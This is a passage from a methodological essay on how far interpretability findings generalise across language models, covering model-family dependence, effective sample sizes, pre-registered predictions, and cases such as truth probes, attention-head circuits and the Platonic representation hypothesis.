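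- The kind of probe, the rule for choosing a layer and the scores at every layer. The rule has to be the same for every model and must not use the test labels.
- A permutation null that repeats the layer search, and the full spread of scores from random directions, separately for each model.
- The score that the text alone allows, and the score from an untrained network of the same design.
- The uncertainty of each score, results on at least one other dataset, and the reason for any threshold.

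Most of these checks need little computing. Garg's text-only floor needs only the published inputs, labels and splits, and Yen's analysis of random directions took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

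## How many independent cases a set of model families provides

Suppose a researcher fixes the text, the truth probe, the layer rule and the threshold in advance, and the probe then passes in all 14 of Vicidomini's models. The law has survived fewer than 14 independent tests, because five of the models are versions of Qwen2.5, and three of those are the 3B size in its general, coding and instruction-trained forms. Once the general version has passed, the instruction-trained version is likely to pass too, so its result adds little evidence.

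Models from different families also resemble each other, because developers train on largely the same public web pages, copy each other's designs and train small models to imitate larger ones. TinyLlama and Llama come from different teams but have the same design, which is presumably why Vicidomini counts six families while counting by developer gives seven. If one of these similarities makes truth readable, two models that share it provide little more evidence than one.

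The overcount gets worse when researchers count comparisons instead of models. Vicidomini found that the angles between truth axes are similar across models, based on 91 pairwise agreements, all positive, with a corrected mean of 0.798. But the 91 pairs come from only 14 models, and each model belongs to 13 pairs, so one unusual model would change 13 of the agreements. In another test, he removed the part of an MLP's output that lay along the truth axis, and truth became easier to read in 17 of 18 interventions. His p-value of 0.00007 is correct only if the 18 results are independent, but they come from at most 14 models, so some of them share a model.

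### Galton's problem and Felsenstein's species

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures. He found that certain customs went together with social complexity, and concluded that societies develop through a common sequence. Francis Galton objected that cultures can share customs because they borrowed them from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor. If ten peoples took a custom from the same neighbour, they provide closer to one independent case than ten. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

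Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how badly the same mistake can mislead biologists. He simulated two traits evolving independently in 40 species, 20 descended from each of two ancestors. The two groups drifted apart in both traits, and a line through two clusters of points nearly always has a slope. A standard test that treated the species as independent found a significant relation between the traits (p < 0.05), although the data were equivalent to about three independent points. A rank-based test did little better (p < 0.065).

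Sampling species at random doesn't make them independent. If two species each give rise to 100 almost identical daughter species, a random sample of 50 from the 200 effectively provides only two independent cases. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) point out in *PhyloLM* that a few hundred new language models appear every day on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and that most new models inherit training data or initial weights from earlier ones. A random sample from Hugging Face would therefore probably contain many relatives of the same few base models.

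### How far the analogy with species holds

Language models have family trees that researchers can partly recover from the models' outputs. Yax and colleagues did this for 111 open and 45 closed models by borrowing a method from population genetics. They treated the beginning of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They found that 128 text beginnings, with 32 samples of each, gave a good balance of precision and cost. To reduce the effect of different tokenisers, they compared only the first four characters of each continuation. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of text $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity of two models is

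$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \; \sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

The similarity between two models is 1 if they produce the same continuations of every text in the same proportions, and 0 if they never give the same continuation. An algorithm from genetics then turns the similarities into a tree. For five models of the Mistral family, whose history is public, the tree had the correct branches. The method is most useful when developers don't disclose a model's origins.

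Such similarities need a baseline, though. *TokenPrint* (2026), which describes a method for tracing a model's origin, confirms that models of one lineage resemble each other far more than models grouped by shuffled lineage labels. But overlapping vocabularies alone contribute 0.027 to the similarity for pairs of Llama models and 0.128 for pairs of Qwen2.5 or Pythia models, so raw similarities are not comparable between families.

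The analogy is weakest in one respect: in a tree, each model would have a single parent. A model can take its design from one developer, its data from another, and its training signal from a third developer's model. This makes models more like Galton's cultures than Felsenstein's species, and the family can be a poor unit for counting cases. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests whether pairs of models learn about 100 tasks in the same order. Correlations between Pythia models of different sizes are high, from 0.75 to 0.87. Those between OLMo-2 models are only 0.43 to 0.58, and all three OLMo-2 models correlate more strongly with OLMo-3 7B, from the next generation (0.59 to 0.70), than with one another. Amber, from the LLM360 project, correlates more strongly with OLMo-2 1B (0.59) than with Crystal, from its own project (0.49).

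Felsenstein allowed one exception to his argument. Ancestry stops mattering if a trait responds almost immediately to the current environment. He warned that even then, a correlation may only reflect a common environment. The same problem can arise with models trained from random weights. They inherit no weights from other models, but their environment is their training text, and most developers use similar text.

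*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that four language models make similar errors about the features of writing systems. It calls the models independent but also takes their agreement as evidence of a bias in the training material that all current models share. If the second claim is right, the four models are good evidence about that material but poor evidence about what a model trained on something else would do.

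Unrelated lineages may arrive at the same solution because the task requires it, and that kind of resemblance supports a law. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that different models often rely on the same interactions between parts of a prompt when they predict the same next token, and that this is more common among advanced models. They leave the cause open. If predicting text well requires these interactions, the agreement supports a law about good predictors. If advanced models agree because their developers use similar data and imitate each other's models, it supports only a statement about today's lineages.

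### The limit on exceptions when none have appeared

The best case for a candidate law is that every tested model passes, and that the models are independent random draws from a large population. Let $p$ be the share of exceptions in that population. Each draw misses the exceptions with probability $1-p$, so $n$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

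$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent models, all passing | Upper limit on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

If 14 models all fit the law, the exception rate could therefore still be as high as 19%, and a single exception among them would raise that limit to 30%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 models with no exceptions. The four families that remained after Chaudhary and colleagues set Qwen aside would leave a limit of 53%, even if all four had fitted the law. No number of passes brings the limit to zero, so sampling alone can't establish a law about every model.

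The calculation also requires a threshold chosen independently of the results, so 14 passes at a threshold of 0.6 would not count if that threshold were picked from Vicidomini's table.

### The discount for families

Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that contain several members of the same household, and it works for model families too. Suppose each family contributes $m$ models, and the results of two models from the same family have a correlation of $\rho$. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over one family has variance

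$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if the models in a family are unrelated, and $m$ if they are interchangeable, in which case the whole family counts as one model. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases.

Fourteen models in six families average 2.33 per family. With $\rho = 0.8$, the design effect is $1 + 1.33 \times 0.8 = 2.07$, so the 14 models count as about 7 independent ones. Using 7 in the formula for no exceptions raises the upper limit from 19% to about 35%. This is approximate because the design effect describes averages rather than the chance of seeing no exceptions.

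Vicidomini's families differ greatly in size, which lowers the effective number further. When sizes are unequal, $m$ is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models. If TinyLlama counts as a Llama, the sizes are 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so $m$ is 3.14 and the effective number drops to about 5. This is fewer than the six families because a plain average gives Qwen2.5 five times the weight of Phi-2. Averaging within each family first avoids this loss.

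The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. If a law has no exceptions, $\rho$ can't be estimated from passes and failures, because every result is the same. The scores behind the passes vary, but there are too few families to estimate $\rho$ reliably from them. For Vicidomini's linear probes on CounterFact, a standard analysis of variance gives a $\rho$ of about 0.68, but leaving out OLMo-2-1B reduces it to 0.21. It is therefore better to report a range. If the families were equal in size, the range would run from 6 independent cases if $\rho$ is 1 to 14 if $\rho$ is 0.

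Even this range assumes that different families are unrelated. If they all learn from similar text, every model has some correlation with every other, and the whole collection behaves like one large family. If the correlation between every pair is 0.2, 14 models count as 3.9 independent cases. Adding models raises this number toward a limit of $1/0.2 = 5$, so testing a hundred more of the same kind would add only about one case.

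Dependence also matters for curve laws, because a curve may predict a new Qwen model well only because it was fitted to other Qwen models. When Yax and colleagues used similarities between models to predict benchmark scores, they left out one whole family at a time and tested the predictor on that family. This shows how well the predictor works on an unfamiliar family, which a random split of the models would not.

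### A sample of no particular population

Random sampling is the least realistic of these assumptions, because the developers of most leading commercial systems don't release the weights. Trott observes that the models available for study exist because they served research or commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of the models that someone could train. He also finds no clear principle for deciding what a representative sample of language models would be.

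Drawing models at random from Hugging Face would solve part of the problem, because the upper limit would then be valid for the models on the site that day. But a candidate law also covers future models, which can't be drawn from today's list. If developers change their data or designs, the share of exceptions can change too. The 19% is therefore the limit that 14 passes would justify under conditions that no published comparison of open models meets, not an estimate of how often the next model will fail.

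### What is supposed to carry over

The number of cases also depends on what counts as finding the same thing twice. With a probe score this is fairly clear, but many interpretability claims are about components. In his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a study that finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M which track noun phrases. Nobody should expect the heads with the same numbers to do this after retraining from a new seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Some broader claim has to carry over, and Trott proposes five axes along which it might:

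- **Functional:** the components do the same job, so that disabling them changes each model's behaviour in a similar way.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

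He considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes the claim stronger and more specific. His best example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. Previous work found them in models of many sizes, where they form at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, paired with the same kind of helper head.

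The truth-probe law could fail in another way if it also included the claim that truth is most readable near the middle of the network.

Trott tested two of the axes on a very simple component, the 1-back head, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. He used four sizes of Pythia (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with nine seeds of each, at 16 checkpoints during training. For each head $h$, he measured the average share of attention that tokens give to their predecessor. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens, this is

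$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

At all four model sizes, strong 1-back heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single smooth curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest $R_h$ across all 36 runs. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their heads reached higher peaks.

The location of the 1-back heads was much less regular than their timing. In Pythia-14M, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across model sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers. A claim about when these heads appear therefore generalizes better than a claim about where they appear.

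Trott correlated the training curves of every pair of runs and found averages of 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement in timing than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises noticeably later. His analysis of what makes two runs similar also treats the 630 pairs formed by the 36 runs as separate observations, so its standard errors are probably too small.

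Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend and did not disable them to test their function. He deliberately chose a narrow set of models, reasoning that a regularity should at least hold there if interpretability is to generalise at all. His 36 runs, nine seeds at each of four sizes, are a good sample for a law about Pythia's training recipe, but for a law about language models they cover only one family and one dataset.

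### One task in three models

In June 2026, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reported a much less regular result from a search for a shared circuit in three models that each use about one billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile dataset. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B share a Llama-style design and have similar training data, but OLMoE, like the Granite models, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its small networks (8 of 64 in OLMoE).

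One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Xu screened each model for four kinds of attention head that earlier work had linked to this task: induction heads, previous-token heads (the same as 1-back heads), name-mover heads and S-inhibition heads. Name-mover heads attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence, while S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and, in the original account, suppress it. Xu then replaced the output of each group of heads with its average over many prompts and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

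| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different kind of head. Disabling the previous-token heads almost destroys the ability in Pythia and improves accuracy in the other two. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, repeating the draw ten times. In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 18 points when the name-mover heads were disabled.

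Xu repeated the search on three more tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and remembering which person lives in which city. On each of the four tasks, no single screen found the heads that mattered most for accuracy in all three models. Three models are far too few to support a law, but they are enough to refute a law that every model of this size solves these tasks with the same kind of head, and the refutation needs no correction for how closely the models are related.

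Xu goes further and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main screen with a comparable effect. The data on the city task don't support this. Disabling the previous-token heads removes 32 of OLMo's 79 points of accuracy and 38 of OLMoE's 91, about two-fifths in both. The disagreement on the name task also depends partly on the measure. Disabling the S-inhibition heads doesn't lower OLMoE's accuracy, but it cuts the correct name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 on the model's internal scale. S-inhibition heads may therefore contribute to the task in all three models, even if they are the main cause in only one.

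Xu hypothesizes from the OLMoE results that mixture-of-experts models of this size build such abilities on previous-token heads. These heads were the most important in three of OLMoE's four tasks. But for a claim about a kind of model, three tasks in one model count as one case, and after one case the upper limit on the rate of exceptions is 95%. The ranking is also close on the year task. Disabling the previous-token heads lowers performance by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task's own heads, but the task's own heads have a slightly larger effect on the model's preference for correct years. Xu calls the evidence a starting point and names other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX, whose results could refute the hypothesis.

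The comparison also doesn't show why the models differ, because it includes only one training run of each. In an earlier experiment with six seeds of a much smaller model, Xu found that the seed changed which heads became induction heads. The seed might also change which kind of head a model relies on.

### Choosing the next model

One reply to counting models is that scientists often learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from a large sample. The formula for a clean record ignores what researchers know about how models differ. Agreement among seven sizes of Qwen2.5 may come from their shared recipe, but a shared architecture or shared training data can't explain agreement between a transformer trained on web pages and a state-space model trained on scientific papers. Xu's three models were more informative than a dozen fine-tuned versions of Pythia would have been.

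Felsenstein describes a student's suggestion that biologists compare pairs of related species, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. Whatever the two seals share cancels out of their difference, and the difference between the seals is independent of the difference between the whales. A researcher can do the same with a small and a large model from each family. In Vicidomini's table, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Granite each provide such a pair, and the linear probe scores higher on the larger model in all three. If size made no difference, this would happen one time in eight. With five families, it would happen one time in 32. Models from the same family are best for testing an ordering law about size, although they add little to the evidence for a threshold law.

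A deliberately varied sample covers only the differences somebody thought of, and it doesn't show what proportion of models are exceptions. Evidence for a law about most models therefore still has to come from something like a random sample. Anthropologists dealt with Galton's problem by dividing some 1,200 peoples into about 200 groups of closely related cultures and choosing one from each group. Interpretability researchers could likewise choose one model from each lineage, though there are far fewer lineages to choose from.

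A law about every model requires a different strategy, because one genuine failure refutes it. After a pass, the researcher should list the features that all the passing models share but the law doesn't require, then test a model within the law's scope that lacks as many of them as possible. If several models qualify, the best choice is one that should fail if a rival explanation is correct. Every model that passed in Vicidomini's table is a transformer with at most about three billion parameters. The truth-probe law covers every language model above one billion parameters, so Mamba-1.4B, which isn't a transformer, would be a better choice than a sixth version of Qwen2.5.

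After a failure, the most useful model to test next is a close relative of the one that failed. For OLMo-2-1B, that would mean running the same probe on the same sentences in OLMo-2 7B. If the larger model also scored low, that would suggest the cause is the training recipe the two models share. A high score would suggest the cause is the smaller model's size or its particular training run, and testing a second seed at the smaller size could distinguish between these.

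## What predictions fixed in advance can show

Suppose two researchers report that a truth probe passes in Mamba-1.4B. The first published the truth-probe law before running the probe. The second ran the probe on 15 models, including Mamba, and then wrote a law that fits all 15. They have the same law and the same scores, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about whether the first researcher has better evidence for it.

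### Prediction and accommodation

William Whewell thought that predicting new facts supports a hypothesis more than fitting facts people already know. The wave theory of light had a famous success of this kind. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson derived from Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory that a small disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. John Stuart Mill replied to Whewell that such successes impress the uninformed, and that a fact agrees with a theory equally well no matter when people learn of it.

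Mill is right that a law fits the scores equally well whether it was stated before or after they were measured, but the order can be evidence of how the law was found. Patrick Maher gives the example of a person who watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. We would give that prediction a probability of 1 in 2. If someone else writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right, we would strongly expect the last one to be right too. The two lists can be identical, but getting 99 tosses right in advance is evidence that the second person has a reliable method of prediction.

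Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argued that the usual fault in a method for building theories is overfitting, in which a formula with many adjustable constants fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from some of the data and predicts the rest, so she can't have fitted the noise in the rest, whereas Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all the data and may have fitted the noise in any of it.

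Annie can remove the suspicion by charging herself for complexity. One way is to choose the formula with the highest value of

$$\log L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the formula and $k$ is the number of adjustable constants. An extra constant then has to raise $\log L$ by more than 1. If we can see that Annie did this, Hitchcock and Sober think Penny's advantage may disappear. Readers of an interpretability paper can rarely see this much. They can count the constants in a curve, but not the layers, prompts and model families that the researchers tried and dropped.

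According to Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the procedure would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Whether the prediction came before the data matters only if it affects that probability. In her example, a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the scores it describes, and the average is no less certain for that. Conversely, a prediction published years ahead gives a claim little support if almost any outcome would have fitted it.

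### Which choices a registration removes

Pre-registration fixes in advance the choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the scores: the layer, the probe, the chat template, the threshold, which models to leave out and when to stop. If a researcher uses these choices to try 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. If Chaudhary and colleagues had registered their list of model families, they could still have dropped Qwen, but readers would have seen the change and could have asked for the result with Qwen included.

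Researchers who fix a prediction in advance still decide what to predict, and they can pick something safe. They can register a flawed design, or a rule for judging the result that leads them to misdescribe it. They can also register several predictions in different places and publish only the successes, unless someone keeps track of all the registrations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

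*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an unusually broad regularity: networks trained with different objectives, on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a good enough network might recover the scene from either.

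"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

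To compare a language model with a vision model, they take $m$ images with captions. For each pair $i$, they find the $k$ other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption and the $k$ other images that the vision model places nearest to its image. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are these two sets of neighbours, the overlap is

$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|$$

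The score is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and averages $k/(m-1)$ if the captions and images are paired at random. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $m = 1{,}024$ pairs, this average is just under 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. On images and captions from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. Language models that overlapped more also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

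The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that more capable models will agree more in how they represent data, and that their representations will converge. Measurements could show the first prediction to be false. The second is much harder to test because the hypothesis does not say how similar the representations will become, how fast or by when. If overlap levelled off at 0.2, that need not count against it, since Huh and colleagues accept that convergence may be limited because different senses carry different information (touch conveys shape but not colour).

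Two studies from 2026 narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. Even unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, which grows with the width of the models. Reporting the best pair of layers raises this chance score further, especially in deep models. The team therefore shuffled how inputs were matched between the models, repeated the whole search, and rescaled the scores so that values typical of shuffled inputs became zero. After this calibration, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the overlap between the models' sets of nearest neighbours remained. The team proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are close to which.

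In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke et al. (2026) found that even the overlap fell substantially when they went from about a thousand test samples to millions. They concluded that the remaining overlap reflects broad similarity of topic. Both revisions came after the data that prompted them, so both needed to be tested on new data.

### The frozen predictions of October 2026

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree because they apply criteria of different strictness to the same models. Two models may give every input the same neighbours but at different distances. They then pass the overlap test but can fail a test based on CKA.

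They offer an explanation for each of the two revisions. When the number of inputs $m$ grows and $k$ stays at 10, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input, so the test becomes finer. The overlap should then depend on the ratio $k/m$, so multiplying $k$ and $m$ by the same factor should leave it unchanged. For the calibration result, they propose that the threshold a calibrated CKA score must exceed follows the highest chance score among the layers. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the raw score does, the trend disappears even if larger models really are more alike.

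The team fixed predictions and tolerances before computing the results. The size trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its similarity to a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models. It is 1 if similarity rises with every increase in size.

| Prediction | Standard fixed in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration lowers the CKA size trend in LLaMA-1 (three sizes) | Drop of at least 0.10 | Held: 0.68 to −0.85 |
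| The trend in LLaMA-1 keeps its sign if each pair of layers is calibrated before the best is chosen | Same sign | Failed: 0.68 to −0.88 |
| Calibration lowers the CKA size trend in Pythia (seven sizes) | Drop of at least 0.10, consistent across sizes | Not confirmed: 0.93 to 0.89 |
| Calibration levels in Pythia follow the order forecast from each model's own activations | Right in at least 277 of 307 comparisons | Held: 307 |
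| Overlap with new text models depends on $k/m$ | Effects of $k$ and $m$ cancel to within 0.03 in the median and 0.05 in 80% of pairs | Held: 0.006, and 15 of 15 pairs |
| A formula forecasts overlap on other test sizes better than two baselines | Its estimator must first pass a check on artificial data | Not run: every estimator failed the check |
| Small image networks trained with two objectives differ by a uniform stretching of distances | False if stretching explains under 20% of the mismatch left by a simple linear adjustment | Failed: 15% |

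The unconfirmed Pythia prediction counts only weakly against the team's explanation. In Pythia the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the calibration level by only 0.0063, so on their account the trend should have survived calibration. They had derived the condition for this before the Pythia test, but they could not forecast the raw scores, on which the registered drop also depended. The result counts against any general claim that calibration removes the CKA trend. It is also compatible with the original Platonic hypothesis, since the larger Pythia models were still more similar to vision models after the correction.

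The 307 correct comparisons concern the scores of shuffled inputs, so they support the account of how the measuring tool behaves but don't bear on whether networks converge. The successful prediction in LLaMA-1 is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because three sizes would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues add that part of the result holds almost by construction once the calibration levels match their forecasts.

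The result on $k/m$ bears directly on Koepke's result. In the team's first experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. After seeing that experiment, the team set the tolerances and restricted the law to $k$ of 10 or more. It then tested the restricted law on three text models (sentence encoders) that it had not yet downloaded. The restriction matters, because with $k=1$ included, only 5 of the 15 new pairs would have stayed within 0.05. Penny could have run the same kind of test.

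The team didn't run the test that would have shown whether they can predict how far the overlap falls, as well as that it falls. The preliminary check was demanding because, in three of its four comparisons, a baseline at least approximately matched the process that generated the artificial data. The team followed their rule and reported the formula as unvalidated. They also published its forecasts, which were typically off by a factor of 2.86 for vision and language models, compared with 2.26 for assuming no change.

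The last prediction in the table concerns the Platonic claim about objectives. The team had proved that two particular training objectives lead to the same ordering of distances in a simplified mathematical model. Within that model, all nine main predictions held. The team had forecast that 90% of pairs would agree on the full ordering at about $2^{33.75}$ training examples, and 94 of 96 agreed at $2^{34}$. In real networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even about nearest neighbours. The results from the simplified model check the proof and the code, and only the result from real networks is about trained networks. That result doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which is about what happens as networks grow, but it shows that sharing the same kind of data isn't enough to produce agreement.

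One registered rule also produced a misleading verdict. The team reduced every model to 128 dimensions to see whether width had caused the CKA trend at fixed layers. The rule was to report a "genuine global loss" if the reduction barely changed the trend. The trend barely changed, but there was no global loss, since it was still 0.70 in the middle layer and about 0.9 in the last. The team calls the verdict false as worded. Registration had prevented them from altering the rule but did not ensure that the rule was sound.

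### The N-criterion

The N-criterion (N for next-token necessity), a hypothesis from May 2026, is a sharper claim about single networks. Under this criterion, a probe can recover a feature from a transformer's residual stream if and only if the model needs that feature to predict the next token. The claim is easy to refute because it rules out recovering any feature the model doesn't need for that prediction.

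The study trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach's music and flight records. The score was a probe's accuracy on the trained network minus its accuracy on the same network before training. For Bach's music, the score for a note's position within the bar, which isn't needed to predict the next pitch, was only 0.006. This result fits the criterion, but the study had not registered it as a prediction.

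For mazes and web-server logs, the author committed predictions to a public code repository before training the models. To predict the next step of a path through a maze, a model needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The author therefore predicted on 27 May that training would raise accuracy for the starting cell by at most 0.10. It rose by 0.152, from about 0.05 to about 0.20.

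The author kept the criterion but added a second mechanism, called carry-through, in which attention copies distinctive parts of the input forward whether or not the model needs them. Useless features should still be absent if the model would have to compute them. On 31 May the author registered one prediction for each part of this revision, using logs from a NASA web server. The size of the first response in a session is part of the input, so the author predicted a gap of at least 0.10, and the measured gap was 0.168. The running count of large responses has to be computed and isn't needed, so the author predicted it would be absent, but its gap was 0.291.

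That count rises with position in the session, so the probe might only have been detecting position. The author checked this afterwards, and the gap was still 0.220. Although the check was unplanned, its result is easy to trust because it could only have helped the hypothesis, and it didn't.

Carry-through has passed one advance test, not the two the author claims. It was invented to explain the maze result, so that result can't also count as a prediction. Describing carry-through as a consequence of architecture is also a problem, because the untrained network has the same architecture. A gap between the two networks must therefore come from something that training added.

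The remaining claim is testable but narrow. It no longer includes a prediction that any feature will be absent, so only a distinctive part of the input that fails to carry forward could refute it. A good test would put a random, meaningless token at the start of every sequence and register in advance a prediction that the gap for its identity in the late layers will be at least 0.10. A model that learned to ignore the token would refute carry-through. The test should also check that the model has learned its task. For Othello, the author found that 82% of the model's moves were legal. For the mazes and the logs, the author checked only how well the model predicted tokens overall and that it had not overfitted, which doesn't show whether its steps through a maze were valid.

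### Numerical bars for an explanation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, also from May 2026, sets four numerical thresholds that an explanation of a network has to meet. The paper first applies them to a transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The first threshold requires the outputs of the explanation and the network to diverge by less than 0.0001 on average. The measured divergence was 0.000174, and the paper reports a near miss instead of changing the threshold.

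The other three passes are much weaker evidence. One bar limits the difference between the explanation's weights and the network's to 0.001, and the difference was zero because the explanation is the trained network itself with labels attached. The other two require a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing components. The original prediction method, a shortcut based on gradients, gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five seeds. The author replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. The correlations then rose above 0.999, but the unchanged threshold no longer tested anything. The paper calls these passes trivial.

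The informative test used the explanation of one seed to predict component effects in four others. It failed on all four, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69, although the outputs met the first threshold in three of them. After these failures, the author proposed that the seeds differ by a rotation. This was then tested on new models, nine seeds of Pythia-70m. Sparse autoencoders trained on one seed reconstructed the other seeds' activations badly, but after a single rotation they explained 85% to 99% of the variation in those activations.

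### Public weights and lenient thresholds

LLaMA-1 and Pythia had been public since 2023 when Shi and colleagues registered their predictions. The team froze its plans before downloading the weights, and file creation times support that order. Outsiders still have to trust that nobody had run the analysis earlier on another machine, and ten of the frozen files are not yet public. The team's reported failures make cheating unlikely, since people who had seen the results would have registered better predictions, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a successful prediction about weights that were already public.

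Predictions about models that don't exist yet avoid the problem. If the developer releases the weights after the prediction is fixed, nobody outside the company could have run the probe in advance. Training a new model after registering the prediction, as was done for the N-criterion, gives some of the same protection, but a small model takes so little compute that a researcher could train one privately first.

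Shi and colleagues also set one threshold that was too easy to meet. *Structure over Geometry* (You et al., 2026) had compared models by their minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the least total length of links, and had taken overlap between trees as a sign of shared global structure. Shi's team predicted that most shared links would merely join an input to its nearest neighbour, and set the threshold at 70% of the shared links. The median was about 88%. But such links make up about 85% of each tree, so randomly chosen links would have met the threshold too, as the team acknowledges. Anyone registering a threshold should first calculate how often the prediction would succeed if the hypothesis were false.

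### The Titius–Bode rule

Even predictions that could easily have failed don't guarantee a law. In the 1760s and 1770s, Johann Titius and Johann Bode published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

Venus has $n=0$, Earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5. Mercury is an exception because the rule fits it only without the second term. The rule gave the distances of all six known planets to within about 5%, but no known planet had $n=3$, a distance of 2.8.

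In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, close to the 19.6 that the rule gives. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap, at 2.77. These were good predictions by Whewell's standard, and the one for Uranus was a fairly severe test by Mayo's. Each known planet was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If Uranus was equally likely to be anywhere in that range, it had about a 1 in 20 chance of being within 2% of the rule.

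The Titius-Bode formula put Neptune, discovered in 1846, at 38.8 astronomical units from the Sun, but it is at 30.1. Nobody had found a mechanism that produces the formula. A more modest explanation is that planets on closely spaced orbits disturb each other, so the orbits that survive tend to be somewhat regularly spaced. Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine (1998) generated random planetary systems with minimum spacings, and rules of this type fitted many of them about as well as they fit ours. The formula's earlier successes therefore supported roughly regular spacing, but people took them as support for the formula itself. A truth-probe law that correctly predicts results for two new model families could go wrong in the same way if the families share a training recipe and the law depends only on model size.

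### A registration for the truth-probe law

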